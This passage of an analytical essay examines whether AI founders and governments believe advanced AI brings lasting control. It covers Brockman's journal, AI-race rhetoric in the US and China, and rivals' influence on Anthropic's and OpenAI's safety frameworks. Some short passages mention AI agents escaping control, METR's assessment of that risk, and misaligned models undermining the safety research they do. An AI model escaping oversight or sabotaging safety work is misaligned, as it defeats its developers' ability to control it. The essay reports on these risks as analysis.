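Brockman's private journal contains the best-known evidence of a financial motive. In late summer 2017 he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Fortune (2026) reported in April that the judge had quoted this line when sending the case to trial. In the same entry, Brockman called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon". He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

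In a deposition, Brockman agreed that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation and said that "it definitely mattered", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that his stake is now worth almost $30 billion. That figure is weak evidence of what he expected in 2017, when OpenAI was a non-profit with a few dozen employees.

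Brockman testified that he wrote the journal only for himself (Cohen, *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*). He therefore had no audience to impress with ambition or idealism. But people write down passing thoughts they never act on. The famous lines also come from hundreds of pages, from which Musk's lawyers chose some passages and OpenAI chose the longer extracts it published in reply.

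In the September letter to Musk, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return" drive their decisions, and that they had not pressed him about control because they thought their equity was good enough. The prospect of money had kept them quiet, but worry about an AGI dictatorship then led them to risk losing their main funder. The journal weakens the evidence that these motives conflicted. If Brockman also thought Musk's terms were bad for "the economics", rejecting them was less of a sacrifice than the letter suggests.

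Brockman applied a similar test to Musk in a November 2017 entry, asking why Musk would not risk personal money on OpenAI if he really thought AGI would "change everything". Two years earlier, Musk had proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. He eventually gave $38 million, according to OPB. That is very little for someone who had described AI as potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat". But Musk might have believed this and still seen no point in funding a laboratory that he couldn't control and expected to lose.

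In August 2018 Altman planned to take no equity in the new company, telling Musk, "I'm not doing this for the money anyway". He added that he might want some if OpenAI turned out to be building something valuable that wasn't AGI. Giving up a stake is much better evidence of good intentions than a statement of them, but it doesn't rule out a desire for status or power. Brockman and Sutskever had worked with Altman for almost two years when they wrote their earlier letter, and they still weren't sure of his motives. They asked him why the title of chief executive was so important to him, and whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation".

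Musk and Altman now accuse each other of commercial motives. Musk says his OpenAI co-founders wanted to get rich, and Altman has described Musk's lawsuit as business competition. "He's a competitor and we're doing well," Altman said, as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*.

### Whether the belief was decisive

The founders clearly expressed a belief in controlling advanced AI, in private and before there was much money to be made. It is harder to tell how much this belief affected their decisions, because a desire for money or status would often have led them to the same ones.

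| Decision | How the control belief explains it | How money or status explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting OpenAI as a non-profit (2015) | Google would not control AGI alone | The founders would gain prestige, and some researchers got shares in Y Combinator's start-ups |
| Refusing Musk's terms (2017) | No one person should control AGI | Brockman and Sutskever wanted better terms and more freedom |
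| Altman taking no equity (2018) | A financial stake might distort decisions about AGI | Money does not explain it, though status might |
| Bringing in investors (2019) | Only billions of dollars could balance Google | Staff and investors could earn large returns |

Money explains the first decision, to found OpenAI, least well. The founders could have started an ordinary company, and Sutskever gave up a great deal of pay by leaving Google. Without the fear of Google, OpenAI might not have existed, or at least might not have begun as a charity. Competition in AI would still have been strong, since Google and Facebook were already spending heavily. By 2019 the motives are much harder to separate, because a laboratory would have needed Microsoft's money whether it wanted to prevent a dictatorship or make a fortune.

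Altman's early emails were also pitches for funding to Musk, who was afraid of DeepMind. Altman might have written much the same emails whether he shared that fear or only knew about it. Musk's own emails are harder to dismiss, because he was funding the project and had no need to please anyone.

The record is also incomplete, because courts and litigants have redacted parts of it and some of the most important conversations took place by phone or in person. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he would rather not put his thoughts on fundraising and hardware in an email. Even a complete record would show only what people said and did, and judging whether the belief was decisive also requires knowing what they would have done without it.

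### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In January 2018 Brockman sent Musk a list of ways to keep the "moral high ground". One was to put more effort into safety, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". Brockman wrote that OpenAI should communicate a "better red than dead" outlook and not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. This reads like a sincere view, but Brockman also called the moral high ground "our biggest tool", so concern for OpenAI's reputation may have influenced the list.

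OpenAI turned this outlook into a promise in the draft charter that Altman sent Musk that April. The draft says that late-stage AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would therefore stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. In its draft announcement of the 2019 company, OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with such an organisation even if OpenAI's investors got nothing.

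In the terms of the race models, OpenAI was promising almost no enmity towards a sufficiently careful rival. A laboratory that kept this promise would give up profit and the chance to shape the future, so keeping it would be unusually strong evidence of motive. But the draft charter leaves the details to "case by case agreements" and names nobody other than OpenAI to judge which rivals qualify. In 2018 the most likely candidate was DeepMind, whose leader OpenAI's founders had suspected of wanting a dictatorship. The charter also says that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, so the promise restrains OpenAI only near the end of a race to which it has already contributed.

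### Anthropic's case for being at the frontier

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Like Altman in his first email, the company starts from the premise that powerful AI is coming whatever any one developer does. It argues that having developers who care about safety at the frontier is therefore better than leaving it to others. Its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety* adds that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so researchers need such systems to study them.

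Neither reason requires the control belief, since someone could accept both and still expect several companies to share the market indefinitely. Anthropic has also privately made a claim closer to the control belief. TechCrunch reported in 2023 that the company had told prospective investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Companies have an incentive to exaggerate such claims to investors, and the close competition among leading models in 2026 suggests that this one was wrong.

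In his essays, Amodei applies the belief mainly to states. His 2024 entente strategy aimed to give democracies a decisive lead, and *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, still treats an AI-powered autocracy as one of the worst outcomes. The later essay also lists AI companies, by implication including his own, among the actors that might seize too much power. In it, Amodei argues against trying to halt development, saying that other companies, and then autocracies, would continue. By September he was calling for the industry to slow down. The change fits fear of what AI might do better than a simple wish for profit, but he wrote these essays for the public as the head of a company that has to persuade customers and regulators.

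### Zuckerberg's argument against control by one party

Ten years after dismissing Musk's fears, Zuckerberg expects superintelligence within a few years. His August 2026 Meta essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, rejects the idea that one company, government or AI should control it. "There is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence," he writes, because people disagree about what makes a good life and a single system would have to favour some people's values over others'. He proposes giving everyone a superintelligent assistant and letting people and institutions keep one another in check.

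However, Zuckerberg accepts much of the reasoning behind the control belief. He writes that if only one business had superintelligence, it would outcompete all the others, and that if only one person had a superintelligence for hacking, they could probably break into almost any system. He disagrees that such concentration is desirable or inevitable. He thinks wide access can prevent it, whereas the strongest form of the control belief is that someone will dominate whatever anyone else does.

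The essay also gives Meta a reason to compete. Zuckerberg writes that power will shift towards large institutions if laboratories that build AI for companies and governments lead, and towards individuals if Meta's principles lead. Altman made nearly the same case in 2015, when he wanted to build general AI first and use it for "individual empowerment". Both men reject control by one party, and each concludes that his own organisation needs to lead.

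Giving people access to an AI system is different from giving them control over it. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta has released the weights of Muse Glimmer and plans to do the same for a version of its larger model, Muse Spark 1.2. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without Meta. People who use Meta's own assistants will depend on the company for updates and for computing power, which it plans to auction to paying users. Meta's policies also let it train its AI on nearly every interaction with the service, though it has added an incognito mode.

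Zuckerberg may believe everything in the essay, but Meta would have good commercial reason to build a personal assistant for billions of people even if he didn't. The product suits a company that already sells those people's attention to advertisers, just as AI for businesses suits its rivals. PPC Land, a trade publication about advertising, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising", which brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter.

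## What governments say and do about an AI race

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation in its November 2024 annual report to Congress was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The freelance journalist who writes the Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare".

The proposal is close to what people who believe advanced AI can be controlled would recommend, because it treats AGI as a single prize that the state should try to win first. But the commission can only advise, and it doesn't explain what the state would gain. Much official talk about an AI race is similarly vague, so what a government sells, bans and funds is usually better evidence of what it believes.

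### What American officials say

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", in July 2025. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the plan's claim that it is "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the plan aims to remove regulatory barriers, speed up the building of AI infrastructure, discourage state AI laws and get government departments to buy more AI.

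The plan promises "global dominance" through wide adoption of American technology. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". This is competition for market share, which a country can lose and later regain. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

In September 2026 Donald Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (Bolt, 2026) reports the slogan alongside his rejection of fears about AI catastrophe. On September 22 he said the United States would keep racing to lead the world in AI, according to *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (Datoc, 2026). The slogan could mean winning control of the future or winning the largest industry of the century. Trump's dismissal of the dangers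 doesn't show which he meant, because someone who expects AI to bring lasting dominance and sees no risk of losing control of it has the strongest reason to race.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been more explicit. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On September 8, he replied to public warnings from researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic about the speed of development: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also quotes him as saying that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters". ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes him as saying that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins.

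These remarks come closer to the control belief than anything in the Action Plan, because they imply that a country that fell behind could not catch up later. They also include a separate claim, that China would not pause even if the United States did. If that is true, an American pause would achieve little. But if China would match a pause that it could verify, the same fear of falling behind is a reason to negotiate one.

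Bessent acted as though negotiation had some chance of success. By September 25 he had led talks with China on AI safety and national security, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026). International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reports that in October he criticised "alarmism" about AI but said that more cooperation with China was desirable.

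Talk of a race can also help a government justify domestic policy. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, the host, Hass, observes that the administration often uses it to argue for producing more energy and regulating AI companies less. An official who wanted both on ordinary economic grounds would have good reason to describe AI as a race.

### Export controls under two presidents

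In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer's article attributes the restrictions partly to the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them partly to "compute governance", the idea of governing AI through the computing power it needs.

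The timing suggests that belief in controlling advanced AI explains the later tightening of export controls better than it explains the first controls in 2022. According to Transformer's article, AGI became a major concern for key officials only after ChatGPT appeared, when ideas such as "decisive strategic advantage" became popular in Washington. Fear of China's armed forces could have been reason enough for the first controls, because advanced chips also help to design weapons and run surveillance systems.

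The best evidence about the Biden administration's motives comes from what officials told reporters in private. In January 2025 Axios reported that every background conversation with Biden's senior staff had come back to the subject of China, and that they calculated every move to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch". Officials have less reason to posture in private, but they were still talking to journalists, and the quoted wording is the reporters'. The report shows how much officials wanted to be first, but not whether they expected the winner's advantage to be permanent.

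The Trump administration has repeatedly loosened controls on chip exports to China. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes national security experts' anger when sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China resumed. The administration later allowed exports of the more powerful H200 under some conditions. Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026) interprets that decision as a signal of American power. Rendall and colleagues take the loosening as a sign that the United States has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

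Sacks defended the sales by arguing that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. This makes sense as a plan to keep customers, and China's dependence could also give Washington leverage later, although chips already in China would keep working after a cut-off. But a government that expected permanent defeat if China got ahead would be taking an enormous risk by selling it the means to do so. Despite Bessent's remark about the day after tomorrow, the sales suggest that commercial competition has shaped Trump's policy more than the control belief has.

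### What China's plans aim at

American fear of losing an AI race dates largely from 2017, when China's State Council set a goal for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Later Chinese documents say much more about using AI than about reaching superintelligence. According to Transformer's article, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its purpose is to spread AI through industry, partly to help the economy cope with an ageing population. In the state newspaper *People's Daily*, China's main economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

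China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, mentions AGI but says only that the country will "explore development paths" for it. The passage, as given in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, also calls for general-purpose and industry-specific models to advance together, with valuable applications driving their improvement. *China's next five-year bet*, a MERICS analysis of the plan's proposed content, lists AI for scientific research and self-reliance in chips among the main themes.

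Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in September 2025 that China was not racing to AGI. They saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project and wrote that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent. Transformer's article adds that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led sprint would need. A year later, *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) still described Chinese officials as focused on domestic uses of AI that they could monitor and steer.

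Chinese criticism of American policy can reflect the same priorities. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarises an article in a Chinese policy journal by the scholar Jiang Yuhao, who objects that huge spending on AI has produced few productivity gains outside the technology sector. Someone who expected AI to decide who rules the world would be unlikely to judge it by productivity, though Jiang does not speak for the government.

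China's restraint may be partly due to limited resources. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If shortage explains the strategy, more chips could change it, so evidence that China is not racing now is weaker evidence of what it would do with American levels of computing power.

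### Evidence of a change in 2026

Some specialists think the emphasis on adoption has misled outsiders. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, agrees that China leads the United States in spreading AI through society, but argues that China is also pursuing state-sponsored AGI. China backs several routes to AGI, including large models, brain-inspired systems and "embodied" AI that learns by acting in the physical world. On this view, putting AI into factories and cities is also a way to work towards AGI.

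The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025) makes a similar case. The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and expects companies such as Alibaba to turn breakthroughs into products. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI "a certainty" and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal.

The strongest documentary evidence of a change is the wording of the new Five-Year Plan. ChinaTalk points out that the plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", which Transformer's article cites as a reason to think the term is less loaded than its English counterpart. Translating it as "general-purpose AI" was reasonable in 2017, but that no longer fits, because the planners already had another name for general-purpose models.

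Chinese companies have become more ambitious too. *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026) reports that Tencent's chief AI scientist, who used to work at OpenAI, wants to build AGI. After the release of Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, an article in The Wire China called it a misconception that Chinese laboratories weren't focused on the frontier.

The critics are right that AGI is now one of China's stated goals. But exploring paths to AGI is a much weaker goal than "racing to and acquiring" it, as the American commission put it. Companies' ambitions are indirect evidence of what the state intends, and good models show only what Chinese laboratories can do. A government could also want AGI without holding the control belief, for the growth it would bring, as it wants fusion power.

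A change in a government's conduct would be better evidence of racing than new wording in its plans. A state preparing for a decisive sprint would have reason to concentrate its chips in a few projects and stop giving its best models away. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on the World AI Conference in Shanghai, notes that Chinese laboratory leaders reported no government pressure to stop releasing their models openly. But it also mentions public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced models. Such restrictions could have commercial motives, but they would fit poorly with a policy aimed only at adoption.

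### Who promotes the race narrative

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that talk of a race could itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since argued that much of the race story is "the most dangerous fiction". Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

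Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that the United States and China compete over AI and will continue to do so. The fiction, in his view, is the narrower claim that China is racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance. He and Loke write that the existing race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it.

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors completed *When the Chips Are Down*, a study of how technology companies have influenced American policy towards China. The Transformer article by one of the co-authors draws on the study and describes two networks that cited the same race to argue for opposite policies.

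The first network was influential under Biden. It included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who chaired a national commission on AI that called for tighter controls on chip-making equipment in 2021. It also included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and two research centres, CSET and RAND, which the foundation Open Philanthropy helped fund. People from these circles took senior technology posts in the White House. The second network has close ties to the Trump administration and includes the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the data company Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel. Its members and Nvidia generally favour exporting American technology and regulating it less.

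Companies have used the race to ask for many things:

- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors.
- Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million.
- A website that Andreessen Horowitz funded claimed that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".
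- OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times, including in support of new data centres and more government use of AI.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds similar language in the submissions from Anthropic and Google.

According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". The OpenAI founders' private emails from that period support the official's suspicion, since the rival they discuss most is Demis Hassabis of DeepMind.

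AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* likewise argues that the race framing is a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them government patronage. These examples clearly show that companies gain from the idea of a race with China, but they are weaker evidence that companies created the idea or changed what officials would have done. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead in AI, and the defence establishment had its own reasons to worry. The companies also want conflicting policies. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and Anthropic wants to stop the sales, so at least one of them has to lose, and the government's fear of China doesn't determine which.

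Even so, the contradiction shows how companies can influence policy. Officials who accept that the country is in a race still have to decide what would count as winning, and the companies with the best access to them can offer a definition that suits their own interests. Some of the people involved may also be sincere. Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, co-wrote the proposal to deter any state from seeking sole control of superintelligence, which is an odd position for anyone who wanted only an unrestrained race.

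### How a false belief could become true

Ó hÉigeartaigh worries more that the race could become real because people believe in it. If the US government declares that it is racing for dominance and restricts China's access to chips, Chinese leaders may conclude that they have to race too. The essay collection presented in Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) contains the same warning, that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can make itself true.

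Some evidence suggests that American rhetoric and policy have begun to intensify the race. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the US AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said its opening line, about a race for "global dominance in AI", made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Liu (2026) argues in *Xi Jinping has made China's hard-tech rise core to his policy* that American attempts at containment have fuelled China's technology drive. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect, in which American controls provoke Chinese countermeasures that lead to harsher controls.

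China's clearest response so far has been to develop its own chips. MERICS reports that the government encourages data centres to switch from American chips to local ones. Any country cut off from an important supply might do this, so it shows a reaction to export controls and not yet a race to superintelligence. It also suggests that US actions may matter more than US statements, since China would have wanted its own chips even if US officials had never mentioned a race.

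However, the United States can't be sure what China intends. Public plans may conceal secret ones, and a programme aimed at superintelligence could look much like a commercial AI project. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) argues that states find it harder to judge a rival's purpose when they can't easily tell military from civilian uses of a technology. If losing would be permanent, officials might reasonably prepare for a Chinese sprint to superintelligence even if it is unlikely. General Groves made the same argument about the German bomb. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme also shows that states can violate treaties they have signed.

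Caution justifies some preparation, but not every kind. Suppose American officials think there is a 20% chance that China is secretly sprinting, and that an all-out American race would raise the chance to 60%. If the United States raced in 100 such situations, China would be sprinting in 60 of them, including 40 where the American race had caused it to. Racing would be worthwhile only if the benefit in the other 20 outweighed the harm in those 40.

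Some precautions help whether or not China is sprinting. The United States could protect its companies' models from theft, watch for unusual concentrations of chips and keep a way to contact Beijing in an emergency. Export controls are harder to judge. They would slow a secret sprint, but they also push China to build its own chip supply and give it a reason to suspect that the United States wants permanent superiority.

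### Alliances around chips and AI

The United States can't control the supply of chips alone, so since 2022 it has worked with allies, particularly the Netherlands and Japan, to keep critical chip-making equipment from China, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. More recently, it has extended controls to cloud computing, which lets foreign customers use advanced chips without importing them. The Biden administration also introduced a "diffusion rule" that limited access to American AI technology in countries worldwide.

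This resembles the first half of Amodei's entente strategy, in which democracies deny their adversaries chips and equipment. Trump's officials have put more effort into exporting American chips, software and standards. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* attributes the difference to two ideas of victory. A government that expects a war fought with AI will guard its best systems even from friendly countries, because chips might be smuggled out of those countries or spies might get in. A government that wants economic victory will treat AI as a market and try to sign up as many customers as possible.

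China is building its own organisation for cooperation on AI, WAICO, headquartered in Shanghai. Its 29 founding signatories launched it at the World AI Conference in July 2026. According to Asia Society's report, WAICO aims to provide infrastructure and skills to the Global South, and no major Western democracy has joined. Xi presented it as a milestone and again described AI as a public good.

Each superpower has reasons to build its bloc even if it doesn't believe that advanced AI can be controlled. Chip controls can serve ordinary military aims, and both superpowers gain customers and influence by supplying other countries with AI. The belief would matter more if either superpower began withholding its best systems from its own partners, because it would be giving up sales and goodwill to keep its lead.

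### The talks of September and November 2026

Trump and Xi met at the White House in late September 2026 and agreed to begin a formal dialogue on AI. They also agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the time, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

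American officials describe the dialogue as one on "superintelligence", but that term covers AI in general, because Trump ordered federal agencies on September 29 to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The name therefore doesn't show that the two governments have discussed systems far more capable than people. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to Trump's use of the term.

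In a speech in New York on November 10, a week before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

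Bessent expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue but warned, as ChinaTechNews reports, that "our interests will not always coincide". The prepared speech sets out what the American side wanted, and China had not necessarily agreed to all of it.

| Subject | Basis for it |
|---|---|
| A formal dialogue on AI | Agreed in September, and described in Bessent's prepared speech |
| A channel for serious incidents | Agreed in September, and described in Bessent's prepared speech |
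| Exchange of testing methods | An expectation in Bessent's prepared speech |
| Exchange of methods for keeping human judgment in command | An expectation in Bessent's prepared speech |
| New guardrails | Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add any |
| Slower development | No commitment |

The incident channel could prevent dangerous misunderstandings, such as one country mistaking the other's escaped AI agent for a deliberate cyberattack. Both governments would want this even if they saw AI as an ordinary technology, much as rival navies want to avoid collisions. Exchanging test methods could help each side judge how dangerous its own models are. Neither step would let Beijing check how fast American companies are advancing, or let Washington check whether China would match a pause.

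## Whether competition has weakened safety work at AI developers

Most race models predict that developers will give up safety for speed when rivals are close. Testing this prediction requires some measure of companies' safety work, such as the staff, computing power and testing time they give it, or the delays they accept for it. Companies disclose very little about any of these, but they do publish safety promises, which an observer could compare from one year to the next.

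### What developers disclose

Anthropic discloses the most about computing power. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), it proposed that laboratories report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee AI agents, and how they allocate computing power. It also published its own figures. From July 13 to 20, safety work used about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic devoted to AI research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

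One week's figure can't show whether the share is rising or falling, and even a falling share wouldn't necessarily mean weaker safety work. If a company's research computing tripled while the share for safety fell from 9% to 6%, its safety researchers would have twice as much computing power. Whether their work had weakened would depend on how fast the dangers grew as the models improved.

OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, which is about a third as large, because Anthropic's is a share of research and OpenAI's is the extra computing used for monitoring.

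In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's trial assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might escape control (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026)). Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer took part.

Staff numbers are becoming a less informative measure of how much safety work a developer does. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research". A developer could therefore shrink its safety team and still do more safety work. But Anthropic also warns that misaligned models could undermine the work they do, so an hour of automated safety research may be worth less than an hour of research by a trustworthy person.

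Delay is the hardest to measure because outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not when it would have released the model without the precautions.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

The best-documented changes are in safety frameworks, the policies in which developers state which safeguards they will apply at each level of capability. Anthropic published one of the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In the version in force from May 2025 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk "below acceptable levels".

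Anthropic replaced that promise on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations alone. An appendix lists what Anthropic promises in relation to competitors. The promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace or greatly speed up large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons development or AI.

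| Situation when Anthropic can't yet show that such a model is safe | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Do not train or deploy it | Delay for as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
| Every rival at or near that level has strong safeguards | Do not train or deploy it | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards match or exceed theirs |
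| A close rival lacks strong safeguards | Do not train or deploy it | No promise to delay |

The old promise was a little weaker than the middle column suggests. A footnote in the October 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was passing a danger threshold without equivalent protections, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate. The new policy turned this exception into the normal rule.

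Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safeguards now applies only if all of those competitors have strong safeguards. If four competitors each had an independent 80% chance of having them, the chance that all four did would be only 41%, and Anthropic would also need "strong evidence" about each one. Its promise to delay while ahead resembles the leader's behaviour in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows.

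In the policy itself, Anthropic gives competition as a reason for the change. It cites "a collective action problem", arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments hadn't seemed sensible "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

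A company's own account of its motives deserves some suspicion, since blaming rivals is more flattering than admitting to impatience. But this account also hurts Anthropic in one way, because customers, regulators and staff learn from it that the company's caution now depends partly on what less careful companies do.

### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons for the new policy. The first is that its danger thresholds turned out much vaguer than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high, and a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

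The second reason is that American politics had turned against regulation. Anthropic had hoped that when its models crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. It found that this had not happened at the federal level, although states such as California had begun to require companies to publish safety frameworks.

These two problems matter because some of the safeguards in the old policy may be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cites a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. A company that promises not to proceed without such security may be promising to stop indefinitely. Anthropic says it could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

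Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears, pausing while careless rivals continue, "has not yet arisen". It kept the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that it had activated in May 2025, whose cost it had found reasonable. The February change is therefore good evidence that expected competition weakened a promise about the future, but not that Anthropic removed a safeguard it was already using.

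The lost promise still mattered. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm is more willing to slow down if it trusts its rival to do the same. If a developer has said it will keep going when others are careless, those others have less reason to hold back, though they may have more reason to become careful. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI credits the policy with more transparency but warns that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

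In exchange, Anthropic took on new duties that make a risky decision easier to see but don't prevent it. It must publish a risk report every three to six months, set public safety goals and grade its progress toward them, and seek outside review when a report on a highly capable model is heavily redacted. If it decides to go ahead because rivals' models would pose much of the risk anyway, it must explain the comparison, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

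In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments", but he considers it more honest to break them openly than silently. On this view, Anthropic might not have kept its old promise under pressure anyway. If so, the new policy does more to reveal the company's intentions than to change its conduct.

In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks doing so is appropriate. It also reported that it had launched the ambitious security research projects it set as goals in February. A later version of the policy gave the trust power to request outside reviews. The July edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still contains the appendix on competitors.

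### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, added an exception for competitors' actions ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI explained that it might adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had no comparable exception and barred it from releasing a model that it still rated a high risk after applying safeguards.

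OpenAI would first have to:

- confirm rigorously that the danger had changed
- announce publicly that it was making an adjustment
- judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's

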